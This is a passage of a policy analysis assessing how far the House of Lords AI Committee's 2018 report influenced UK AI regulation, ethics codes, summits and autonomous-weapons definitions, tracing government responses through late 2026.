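# The House of Lords AI Committee's Influence on UK AI Policy

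## The committee, its 2018 report and ways to measure its influence

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Committee) consisted of 13 members of the upper house of the UK Parliament, who spent nine months in 2017 and 2018 studying the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, chaired it. Its only report, *AI in the UK*, was published on 16 April 2018. The committee advised against a general AI law for the time being, wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, and proposed a voluntary ethical code. Ministers accepted some of these recommendations and rejected others. Their agreement with a recommendation does not by itself show that the committee influenced them.

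### What a Lords committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a small group of members that the House appoints to examine a subject. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* describes two main types in the Lords: permanent committees, which cover broad subjects, and special inquiry committees, which examine one current issue and finish within a year. The AI Committee was the second type, which the 2017 edition of the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings* calls an "ad hoc" committee.

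Under those rules a committee may send for "persons, papers and records". Witnesses usually attend voluntarily, and a committee issues a formal summons only as a last resort, when someone has refused repeated invitations and their evidence is vital. The power does not cover members of the House of Commons, so Matt Hancock, an MP and the digital minister at the time, gave evidence by invitation. After taking evidence, the members agree the text of a report by majority. Dissenters can propose amendments but cannot publish a minority report. The minutes record any vote.

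Governments have undertaken to answer select committee reports in writing, within two months if possible. The House then usually debates the report, often on a neutral motion to "take note" of it, which does not commit anyone to act. A committee cannot make law, spend public money, give orders to a regulator or oblige a minister to accept its advice. If a recommendation requires a new statute, Parliament must still pass a bill.

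An ad hoc committee ceases to exist once it has reported, so the AI Committee had dissolved before ministers replied. Its former members could then press ministers only as individual peers. Lord Clement-Jones did so when he opened the Lords debate of 19 November 2018, calling the government's reply "a mixed scorecard" (Hansard, 2018). The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's committee work, returned to the recommendations in December 2020 (UK Parliament, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report*, 2020).

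### The inquiry

The House appointed the AI Committee on 29 June 2017. Its members included Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers and the Bishop of Oxford. Several members declared interests related to its subject. Lord Clement-Jones was a partner in the law firm DLA Piper and co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI. Lord Hollick was a director and shareholder of the engineering company Honeywell, and Lord Levene chaired the British arm of the defence contractor General Dynamics.

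The committee issued a call for evidence on 19 July 2017 and received 223 written submissions. Between October and December it questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. The witnesses included computer scientists, lawyers, investors, campaigners, the Information Commissioner (who enforces data protection law) and two ministers. The governments of China, Japan and South Korea sent written evidence. Members visited the BBC, the AI company DeepMind, and Microsoft's laboratory and two start-ups in Cambridge. They also held a round table with smaller firms at the trade body techUK, and a data science company taught them how to program a neural network. The committee commissioned a history of British government policy on AI and concluded from it that earlier programmes had suffered from unclear objectives and too little evaluation.

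The committee used the government's definition of AI, technologies that perform tasks which would otherwise require human intelligence, and added that current systems can usually learn or adapt. Unless it stated otherwise, it meant "narrow" AI, systems that do particular tasks. It saw "little to no progress" towards machines with the full range of human abilities, and considered the real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Its advice about law therefore mostly concerned systems that help to decide on a mortgage, diagnose an illness or steer a car.

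Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that the committee had made 74 recommendations. The House of Lords report ends with 74 numbered items under the joint heading "conclusions and recommendations", but bookmarks in the PDF label 38 of them as conclusions and 36 as recommendations. Some of the conclusions are observations that any government could easily agree with, such as the statement that AI is a growing part of many people's lives. If the committee's success is measured by the share of "recommendations" that ministers accepted, the result will depend on which total is used.

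### The bodies on which the committee relied

Much of the work that the committee wanted done it gave to three organisations that it had not invented. Ministers announced all three while the inquiry was under way:

- The Office for AI was to be a unit of civil servants, shared between the business and digital departments, that would manage AI policy.
- The AI Council was to be an industry-led group that would promote AI across the economy. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive, had proposed it in a review for the government in 2017.
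- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was to advise government on the safe and ethical use of data and AI. Hancock told the committee that it would not be a regulator.

The committee worried that these bodies would overlap, and it allocated tasks among them rather than propose another. In an appendix, it gave the Office for AI the job of finding gaps in regulation and writing a national policy framework, which the AI Council would oversee. The CDEI would introduce the ethical code. The Alan Turing Institute, the national research centre for data science and AI, received tasks on skills and university spin-out companies. It was sensible to avoid adding another body, but much of the report then depended on organisations that had no settled membership, budget or legal basis in April 2018.

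### The main recommendations

Witnesses disagreed about whether AI needed new law. The committee gave its view in paragraph 386: "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." The qualification "at this stage" left open a cross-sector AI law later. The committee said existing sector regulators were best placed to consider how any later regulation would affect their sectors, and it told the Office for AI, together with the CDEI, to identify any gaps in existing regulation. This paragraph contains the 2018 report's best-known advice, but the PDF bookmarks class it as a conclusion, and none of its sentences begins "We recommend".

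In paragraph 387, the committee said it expected that the extra burden on regulators might be substantial. It recommended that the government seek advice from the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, on keeping regulators, particularly the Information Commissioner's Office, "adequately and sustainably resourced". The committee also wrote in the report's summary that regulators must have adequate powers as well as resources, but the recommendation covers only resources.

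In paragraph 391 the committee recommended an annual report to Parliament on progress against its own recommendations and the government's other AI policies, with a clear role for the Office for AI. One witness had suggested a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee the use of AI in government. The AI Committee declined to recommend one, so the annual report would have been Parliament's main way of tracking the advice after the committee ended.

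The committee thought Britain could not match American or Chinese investment and should become known for AI ethics instead. In paragraph 403, it therefore recommended that the government convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies large and small, academics and civil society would attend "on as equal a footing as possible" and develop a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of AI.

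That ambition rested on the AI code. Many companies were already writing ethical principles of their own, and the committee saw plenty of good will but little co-ordination. In paragraph 417 it offered five principles as a starting point:

1. Developers should create AI for "the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. AI should operate on "principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use AI to erode people's privacy or their rights over data, whether as individuals, as families or as communities.
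4. Every citizen has a right to an education that equips them to flourish "mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI.
5. Nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings.

In paragraph 418, the committee outlined how the code might work. It would have no statutory basis, "at least initially". An outside organisation such as the CDEI could check whether the companies and public bodies that had signed up were complying, advise those that fell short and, in extreme cases, withdraw a seal of approval. In paragraph 420, the committee formally recommended that the CDEI, with help from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, draw up and promote a code for both the public and private sectors "with a degree of urgency". It added that the code could in time provide the basis for statutory regulation. The committee's press notice, UK Parliament's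 *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), put the principles near the top and presented the code as suitable for international adoption too.

Yet the 74 numbered items include neither the five principles nor the seal of approval. The only paragraphs they include from this part of the report are 419 and 420. Ministers could therefore answer every item without taking a position on the principles.

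The last of the main recommendations concerns weapons, a subject the committee admitted it had not explored in depth. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Other countries' definitions were much less demanding. The United States considered a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A government with a very demanding definition can truthfully say it has no autonomous weapons while developing machines that its allies would call autonomous weapons. In paragraph 345 the committee concluded that the British definition was "clearly out of step" and limited the country's part in international talks. In paragraph 346 it recommended that a panel of military and AI experts agree a new definition, the same as or similar to that used elsewhere,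 within eight months of publication, which meant by mid-December 2018.

### Four grades of influence

The statement that a committee "influenced" policy can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

Citation is the weakest sign of the committee's influence. When a minister, an official or a later committee mentions the 2018 report in a speech or document, it shows that they knew of the report and thought it worth naming, perhaps only to support a decision already made.

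A slightly stricter test of influence is whether the government states, usually in its written response, that it shares the committee's view or accepts a recommendation. Departments often do this by listing things they are already doing, so agreeing may not require them to change anything.

A recommendation is adopted when the government does all or part of what the committee recommended, for whatever reason. The evidence has to be an event, such as a summit taking place, a code being published or money reaching a regulator, while a promise counts only as agreement.

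The strongest claim of influence is that the committee caused a policy, meaning that without the committee the policy would have come later, in a recognisably different form, or not at all.

The first three can occur without the fourth, as an invented case shows. Suppose that in March the health department signs a contract for a system to publish every hospital's ambulance waiting times, but does not announce it. In June a Lords committee recommends that every hospital publish these times. In August ministers accept the recommendation "in full", and the following year they launch the system with a press release that quotes the committee. The government has cited the committee, agreed with it and adopted its recommendation, but the waiting times would have appeared on the same day without the committee.

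The grades do not always come in order, either. A department can adopt an idea without saying where it came from, and a search for citations will then miss real influence. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the committee, so a judgment about cause has to rest on circumstantial evidence: what ministers had already decided before April 2018, who else was pressing for the same thing, whether the policy has some detail peculiar to the committee's version, and what the decision-makers have said about their reasons.

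Some of the recommendations suit this kind of test much better than others. The committee called for a London summit by the end of 2019 and an expert panel within eight months, and these are specific enough that if they had appeared on time, it would have been hard to attribute that to chance. Paragraph 386, which advised against a general AI law, is harder to test because a government with no wish to legislate would have acted the same way without the advice. Ministers had also told the committee in written evidence, months before it gave them much the same advice, that sector regulators should take part in adapting to AI where necessary.

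## What UK governments did with the recommendations

Ministers answered the AI Committee's recommendations in writing three times. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) led the first reply, the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), in June 2018. In August 2020 the science minister, Amanda Solloway (2020), answered the Lords Liaison Committee's questions about progress. The Liaison Committee then published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* (the 2020 follow-up). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) led the reply to that report, the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Ministers agreed with the advice on regulation but at first refused to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. They responded to most of the other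 recommendations by describing work already under way.

### Work that had begun before the committee reported

The government's Industrial Strategy of November 2017 had named AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges". The Hall-Pesenti review had proposed the AI Council and "data trusts", arrangements for organisations to share data on agreed terms. Ministers had announced the AI Council, the CDEI and the Office for AI before the committee reported, so the committee did not cause their creation, though it could still have influenced what they did.

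The AI Sector Deal, a package of up to £0.95 billion from government, industry and universities, was far too large to have been put together in response to the committee's report, which came out at most two weeks earlier, in April 2018. Solloway told the Lords that the government's work had begun with the deal "shortly after the Lords AI Committee published its report", but BEIS described the deal as delivering on the Hall-Pesenti review.

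Nine of the 74 numbered items concerned the CDEI. BEIS acknowledged that it had answered these only partly or not at all, because the government was still setting up the CDEI and would soon consult on its role. The department called the committee's advice "an invaluable contribution" to the CDEI's first work programme, but did not commit the CDEI to any of the tasks.

### Regulation

Paragraph 386 advised against a general AI law, and BEIS replied, "The Government agrees with the recommendation." It then listed the 2017 Industrial Strategy's commitment to "agile" regulation, a new working group of ministers on future regulation, and a £10 million fund to help regulators deal with new technology. The committee had already welcomed that fund in paragraph 386. Ministers had given the committee a similar view in their own evidence, so agreeing required little change from them.

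In the same paragraph, the committee told the Office for AI and the CDEI to look for gaps in existing regulation. Progress was slow. The ministers' working group met in October 2018 and February 2019, according to Solloway. It led to a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) on regulating new technologies in general. By February 2021 a group of 32 regulators and other organisations was discussing AI, and DCMS said a sub-group would "identify gaps". The Liaison Committee had repeated the advice against cross-cutting regulation in the 2020 follow-up. It also wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to have a training course ready for other regulators by July 2021, and DCMS replied that a course "may" result.

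The most prominent citation of the 2018 report came in the National AI Strategy, which the UK Government published in September 2021. Its authors recalled that ministers had agreed with "the House of Lords' view" in 2018, and quoted paragraph 386. They gave four reasons for sector-led regulation:

- It is hard to say which part of a system counts as AI, and many of the harms are not specific to AI.
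- Uses of AI are so varied that someone will always have to work out the detail use by use.
- Individual regulators can respond faster than the government can agree a regime for every sector.
- The effects of AI are difficult to separate from those of other technologies.

The government then said it was time to decide whether "our existing approach remains the right one". It was concerned that different regulators might impose contradictory requirements or leave some problems unaddressed, and that data protection law might come to dominate AI regulation even though many AI systems use no personal data. International standards might also overtake a national approach. The government would therefore compare its 2018 position with alternatives, including removing some existing rules and adding principles or rules for AI across all sectors.

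In 2021 the government called the committee's sentence about sector regulators "the UK's 2018 policy position". The committee had influenced how the government worded its policy, but ministers already held the view.

The strategy promised a white paper for early 2022. In May of that year Lord Parkinson, answering for the government in a debate on the 2020 follow-up, said it would come later in the year. Ministers were considering "a set of cross-cutting principles" on common issues such as safety, according to the extracts in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022). The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, appeared in March 2023. It left AI to existing regulators and gave them five principles to apply, which *Governance of AI*, a later report by a House of Commons committee, lists as:

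1. safety, security and robustness
2. appropriate transparency and explainability
3. fairness
4. accountability and governance
5. contestability and redress.

The white paper's principles overlap only modestly with the AI Committee's five. Both lists include fairness, and the white paper's "explainability" is close to the committee's "intelligibility". Its safety principle partly resembles the committee's rule that AI should never have the power to hurt people. But the white paper has no counterpart to the committee's principles on the common good and the right to education, and no separate principle on privacy. The committee's list does not mention accountability or a way to challenge a decision. The white paper's list was also meant for regulators, whereas the committee wanted companies and public bodies to sign up to its code. The white paper's principles are much closer to those that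 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019 with British support, which also cover fairness, transparency and explainability, safety and accountability.

### The AI code

BEIS wrote that "high level themes" were emerging in the ethics of data and AI, that the committee had highlighted some of them, and that many were not new. It did not promise a code. The CDEI would choose its projects after a public consultation. Two years later, Solloway thought it was "too early" to assess the CDEI, which had sent ministers its first formal report, on online targeting, in February 2020.

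The closest thing to a code came from other organisations, the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service, which issued guidance in 2019 on using AI in the public sector. The Alan Turing Institute wrote the part on ethics and safety, which became the government's official framework for public bodies. The committee had wanted the Turing Institute to contribute to the code, so there is some resemblance, but the guidance did not extend to private companies and lacked the committee's proposed system of signatories, outside checks and a seal of approval. Solloway mentioned the guidance in reply to a question about making developers aware of risks, and did not connect it with the code. At most, the government adopted half of the idea, and there is no sign that it did so because of the committee.

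By December 2020 the Lords had changed their request, and the Liaison Committee wanted the CDEI to publish national standards, with one framework for developing AI ethically and another for its use by policymakers and businesses. DCMS replied that the government was still considering the CDEI's future functions. The planned functions were monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, but not setting standards. The code had not appeared by February 2024, when the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

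### The summit

The committee wanted a global summit in London by the end of 2019. BEIS replied by describing the new AI bodies and the Sector Deal but did not mention a summit. The Liaison Committee later asked whether the government planned to hold one. Solloway pointed to London Tech Week, an annual technology event "open to all countries". She added that Britain had signed the OECD's recommendation on AI and the G20's principles. By then, other organisations had produced the kind of common framework that the committee wanted the summit to develop.

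Rishi Sunak's government held an international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four years later than the committee had proposed and for a different purpose. The committee had wanted companies and civil society to help write an ethical framework for AI in general. The Bletchley summit was mainly about the safety of the most capable "frontier" models, and its main product was a declaration by governments. It also followed a year of rapid progress in chatbots after the release of ChatGPT, which gave ministers a much more recent reason to call a meeting. The summit and the recommendation share the idea that Britain should bring countries together on AI, but that is too general to count as adoption of the recommendation, let alone as evidence that the committee caused the summit.

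### The definition of autonomous weapons

The government rejected the recommendation to redefine autonomous systems more plainly than any other. BEIS reported in June 2018 that the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system" and that UN talks had not yet agreed on one. Solloway gave the same answer in August 2020, arguing that there was "no common standard against which to align".

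Six months later, the government had partly changed its position. DCMS agreed that official definitions should not diverge from those of Britain's allies, and reported that the UK had accepted NATO's latest definition of an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters". Unlike the old British definition, NATO's does not require the system to understand "higher-level intent", so it covers more machines.

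But the committee was concerned about weapons, and DCMS said Britain had "no operative definition" of an autonomous weapon system. The United States still had a broad definition, based on whether a weapon could select and engage targets by itself. France's was far narrower and required a total absence of human supervision. The French example supports Solloway's point that there was no single standard to adopt. Even so, Britain could have chosen a definition close to an ally's. Without a definition, it remained hard to say which British weapons were autonomous.

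The change came over two years after the committee's deadline and counts as partial adoption. It came through NATO rather than the expert panel the committee had recommended, and ministers did not credit the peers. But the Lords had kept asking, and DCMS set out the new position in reply to them, so their pressure may have contributed. In the May 2022 debate, Lord Parkinson promised "an updated statement of our position" on lethal autonomous weapons as part of a new defence policy. A later Lords inquiry examined the subject again.

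### Smaller recommendations

Some of the less prominent recommendations are easier to assess. The table shows BEIS's 2018 replies and Solloway's account of later events.

| Recommendation | Reply in 2018 | Later event | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund for smaller AI companies | Refused, because the fund was open to all sectors | None reported | None |
| Seek the National Audit Office's advice on regulators' resources | No mention of the Office; ministers cited £10 million for regulators and £9 million for the CDEI | None reported | None |
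| Report progress to Parliament every year | No commitment | Ministers gave an update in 2020 after the Liaison Committee asked | None |
| Make research applicants consider misuse of their work | Accepted, as part of existing ethics checks | The national research funder planned principles for AI researchers | Agreement |
| Publish a framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018 | Work was "ongoing" | Guiding principles in July 2019; a fuller framework still in preparation in August 2020 | Partial adoption, late |
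| Create conversion courses of three to six months | A new master's programme, with conversion courses as a general aim | 2,500 places on master's-level conversion courses, due to start in September 2020 | Partial adoption |

The government funded conversion courses, but they were closer to the one-year master's degrees that the Hall-Pesenti review had already suggested than to the committee's short courses. They are therefore not clearly a success for the committee.

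Guidance on explaining AI decisions has a similar history. The committee had said that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions. The health department objected in 2018 that many medical uses would rely on deep learning, whose workings are hard to explain, and that accepting the recommendation could disrupt existing programmes. The committee had also asked the CDEI to write guidance on intelligible AI. Instead, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing Institute wrote the guidance, which appeared in draft in December 2019. The Hall-Pesenti review had named those two bodies for the task, so it is the more likely source.

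### The national strategy and the Cabinet committee

In 2018 the AI Committee recommended a national policy framework for AI and a clear decision about which Cabinet minister was responsible for it. BEIS answered this group of recommendations in three paragraphs, all about the Alan Turing Institute. The 2020 follow-up was more specific, calling for a Cabinet committee on AI whose first task would be to commission and approve a five-year strategy.

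The government published a strategy nine months later, in September 2021, but the AI Council had also recommended one in its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021. The council was already working on the Roadmap before the Lords' request. Solloway had written in August 2020 that the council's working groups would finish at the end of that year and then make recommendations. DCMS replied to the peers in February 2021 that the government was considering the Roadmap's call for a national strategy, and that such a strategy would also deal with Cabinet committees. The law firm Slaughter and May titled its article on the reply *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*.

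Hall credits her earlier review with Pesenti, telling MPs that it had in effect produced both the national strategy and the AI Council, according to a UK Parliament transcript. She has an interest in crediting her own review, but the AI Council did come from it and then asked for the strategy.

The strategy's details are not evidence of the Lords' influence either. The government planned for ten years instead of the five the Lords had proposed, and it did not first set up the Cabinet committee that was supposed to commission the work. It did adopt the general idea of a strategy, but several bodies were urging that at the time. The peers may have added to the pressure, but there is little reason to think that without them there would have been no strategy or a very different one.

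On 30 November 2026, almost six years after the Lords Liaison Committee recommended a Cabinet committee on AI, the Prime Minister's Office announced a "new dedicated AI Cabinet Committee", chaired by Burnham, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). The announcement does not refer to the Lords, and the government apparently acted for its own reasons. Burnham's stated concern was that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement, whereas the Liaison Committee had been worried about poor co-ordination between departments.

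### Government policy in late 2026

Sector-led regulation continued after the governing party changed in 2024. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that existing regulators were "best placed to understand the risks" of AI in their sectors, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Paragraph 386 also contains the words "best placed", but the phrase is too common to show where the minister got it.

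On 16 July, peers again pressed for a general law. The minister replied that the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred "context-specific regulation" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One peer asked whether regulators would have the skills and resources for their growing workload, a concern much like one the AI Committee had raised in paragraph 387. The minister said regulators would be able to recover more of their costs through fees.

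The new Burnham government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that month. Peers asked an urgent question about the decision, and Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reported pressure on ministers to clarify their funding and strategy for AI. Responsibility moved towards the centre of government and the business department. The Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published the October speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

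Ministers have since sought some powers over AI companies without proposing a cross-sector AI law. In October they tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from attack. The clause would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted ministers to go further. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the current arrangements, including no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory reporting of incidents and no power to stop dangerous activity.

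In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which is separate from the Lords committee of the same name. He read from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, according to the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

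Burnham responded by seeking a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety among the G20 countries, which Britain will chair in 2027. The target date is the group's summit that November. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on international principles first, Business Quarter reported. He also acknowledged that the cyber security bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The government has not set a timetable for a domestic AI law.

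## The case for and against the committee's approach to regulation and ethics

The AI Committee never set out its case against a general AI law as a single argument. Paragraph 386 gives only the conclusion. The reasons are in the evidence that the committee found "persuasive" and in its proposal for an AI code, and they amount to five claims:

1. AI is too varied for one set of rules.
2. Existing law, especially data protection law, already covers most of the harms.
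3. Sector regulators know their own fields better than a new AI regulator would.
4. An early law may soon be out of date, and it may deter innovation.
5. A voluntary code can provide common standards in the meantime.

The claims about early law and the voluntary code depend on timing, so they could have been right in 2018 and wrong by 2026. The other claims, if true, would still count against a cross-sector AI law today.

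### What witnesses wanted in 2018

The committee sorted its witnesses into three camps (House of Lords report, paragraphs 373 to 383). Some thought existing law was enough. The trade body techUK, which represented more than 950 companies, said that worries about AI were mostly about data, and that data protection law was already sufficient. A group of AI professors pointed out that most AI is part of products that regulation and liability law already cover. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, advised waiting to see whether any real gaps appeared.

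Others wanted to proceed cautiously and in stages. The law firm Kemp Little warned that detailed legislation can be almost out of date by the time it is enacted, and Baker McKenzie, another law firm, wanted the government to encourage ethical frameworks before legal ones. Joseph Reger of the technology company Fujitsu went further and said that AI did not need regulation "because it is a competitive race".

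A third group wanted immediate action. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics argued that nobody could guarantee unbiased algorithms and that delay would perpetuate injustice. The law firm Bristows thought strict rules could help companies too, because such rules make the public trust risky technologies like aviation.

The committee remarked that few witnesses had given "any clear sense" of what specific regulation it should consider. This was a reasonable complaint, since the committee needed specific proposals before it could recommend a law. But two paragraphs later it reported a fairly concrete proposal from ORBIT, an organisation that promotes responsible research in computing, for an AI regulator that would help to develop standards and have the power to enforce them. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also wanted an independent supervisory body. Against these proposals, the committee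 cited several witnesses who thought a new regulator would be premature or would overlap with existing ones.

Later advocates of legislation have made much more specific proposals, which ministers cannot dismiss as vague. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024), drafted for the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, covers discrimination in high-risk decisions, complaints to employment tribunals and employers' liability. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made 20 recommendations on AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that they include prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

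### Is AI too varied for one law?

Chris Reed, a law professor, told the AI Committee that it would be "inappropriate and impossible" to write a regulatory regime for all AI. Jerry Fishenden, an expert on digital government, added that companies might stop calling their products AI to avoid the rules.

Different uses of AI raise different legal questions. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 on the case for a cross-sector AI law, the Labour peer Baroness Antrobus argued that AI in warfare needs its own rules (Hansard, 2026). A system that selects military targets raises questions about the law of armed conflict that do not arise when a bank uses AI to assess a mortgage.

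Yet very different uses can share some rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, consulted a panel of experts before publishing *Regulate to innovate* (2021). The institute accepted that the detailed questions vary considerably between industries, but argued that AI raises the same general problems everywhere: who acted, what caused the harm, who is accountable and who is in control. It therefore proposed two layers of rules. A central body would oversee AI-specific statutory rules that applied in every field, and each regulator would write a code of practice for its own sector. A statute might, for example, give people a right to an explanation of important automated decisions. The financial regulator would then work out what a lender has to explain, and the medicines regulator would do the same for a diagnostic tool.

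The AI Committee's own code had a similar structure, with common principles and "sector-specific variations" where necessary. So the committee thought common standards for AI were possible, but it disagreed with the institute about whether they should have legal force.

Fishenden's objection is harder to answer, because any AI law needs a definition of AI. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Janis Wong of the Law Society said that a very technical definition may not work well, while a broad one will catch older and low-risk software. Grading the duties by risk would reduce the problem, since few duties would apply to a harmless program that fell within the definition.

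### Does existing law cover the harms?

Companies that use AI are still subject to the law. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness argued that legal responsibilities are the same whether a decision comes from AI or from linear regression, a much older statistical method. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued a statement on who is liable under the law of England and Wales when AI causes unintended harm. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explained in *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that the statement is guidance and does not bind the courts.

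The AI Committee was less confident about this than paragraph 386 suggests. Reed had assured it that "the law will find a solution" to questions of liability, but he also warned that claims could be extremely slow and expensive if the designers were abroad. Karen Yeung, another law professor, pointed out that by the time a court found one, "somebody will have been harmed already". The committee could not tell whether existing remedies were sufficient, so it asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law, to investigate.

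Yeung later advised the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose 12 members come from both Houses. It took evidence from July 2025 and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The members found many laws that might apply to AI, but thought the overall picture was "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate regulation. They also objected that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, since those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks.

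One harm they mention is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. An invented case shows how the gaps could combine. A warehouse company buys a program that scores its staff by how fast they work. The program marks down a disabled packer whose pace drops late in the shift. A manager glances at the score and dismisses her.

The packer has lost her job, and other disabled workers may lose theirs wherever the program is in use. The data protection regulator could investigate how the employer used her data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could look into discrimination. But neither regulator could have tested the program before it went on sale, and neither can give her the job back, so she must go to an employment tribunal for that.

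The packer's claim could fail at several points. She may never learn that a program was involved. If she does, she needs to know why her score fell, and the developer may be the only one who can explain it. Data protection law has safeguards for automated decisions, but the employer can reply that a manager made this one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed that defence in its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), arguing that a person's mere presence does not make human involvement meaningful. If the packer wins, the employer pays. If the employer's contract with the developer rules out a claim for the loss, the developer has less reason to fix the program for its other customers.

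The committee's proposals would help with some of this. With a duty to disclose the use of AI, the packer would know about the program. A duty of due diligence would require the developer to check the program for the problem before selling it, and a central regulator would give the packer somewhere to complain. She would probably still need the tribunal to get her job back. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, a scholarly article, argues more broadly that AI governance concentrates on preventing harm and does too little for people whom AI has already harmed. This criticism applies to the committee's approach, but it would also apply to a new law that dealt only with prevention.

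### Are sector regulators enough?

The AI Committee's preference for existing regulators has held up better than its other claims. In the June 2026 debate Lord Harper, a former Conservative cabinet minister, opposed a single AI regulator and argued that existing regulators should apply common principles, balancing them against their duties on growth and innovation. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, thought one body could not cover health, education, defence and the media. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that regulators understand the risks and competition in their own markets, and that consistency should not always come first (Hansard).

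Lord Harper added to the 2018 advice by calling for "a relatively short piece of legislation" that would oblige regulators to adopt the principles. This would preserve their expertise while removing an obvious weakness of voluntary principles, which regulators with other priorities can neglect. He also wanted Parliament to act quickly, and cited the slow progress of the Online Safety Act as a warning.

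Lord Holmes of Richmond, a former member of the AI Committee, opened the debate by calling for a cross-sector law. He asked the minister what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. Baroness Lloyd answered by defending regulators' knowledge of their markets, which does not help where there is no regulator. The warehouse in the example above is one such case, since no regulator oversees warehouses in the way that the financial regulator oversees banks.

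Funding is another difficulty. At least 13 British regulators have AI-related responsibilities, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that the regulators needed more funding and closer co-operation. The AI Committee had foreseen the problem. The Information Commissioner told it in 2017 that giving advice while data protection law was changing felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car".

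More money would help, but a system with 13 regulators needs scarce technical experts in 13 places. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted larger budgets and formal arrangements for regulators to share staff and information. The case for keeping sector regulators is strong, and neither the institute nor the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed abolishing them. But there is a much weaker case for leaving them without a central body that can pool expertise and deal with cases no regulator covers.

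### Would an early law have done more harm than good?

The fear that a law would soon be out of date was reasonable in 2018. A statute written for that year's systems, which were each built for a particular task, would have suited later general-purpose chatbots badly. But Kemp Little's warning was about detailed, prescriptive law. Rijo reported that the Joint Committee on Human Rights preferred a statute that set broad principles and left the details to codes of practice, which are easier to update. Such a law would have stayed current for longer.

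The effect on innovation is harder to judge. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in June that red tape favours large companies with compliance departments over small newcomers, and that strict regulation would put Britain at a disadvantage. Lord Holmes thought Britain did not have to choose between regulation and innovation, and said that regulation had helped the British telecoms industry to grow. No speaker quantified the costs or benefits of a cross-sector law. Companies that sell AI in the European Union must comply with its AI Act whatever Parliament does, so not passing a UK law spares British exporters less than it seems to, although Wong reported that businesses were finding parts of the EU law uncertain.

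The AI Committee's phrase "at this stage" left room for a change of mind, but paragraph 386 gives no test for when that stage ends, so ministers can keep saying that it is too early. Lord Holmes complained in 2026 that "wait and see" had become the policy.

### Could a voluntary code fill the gap?

Mike Lynch, the founder of the software company Autonomy, told the committee that voluntary measures could not work for AI. He said there was no agreement or precedent on what was acceptable, so different people would settle open questions differently. He thought only legal frameworks and appropriate regulation would work.

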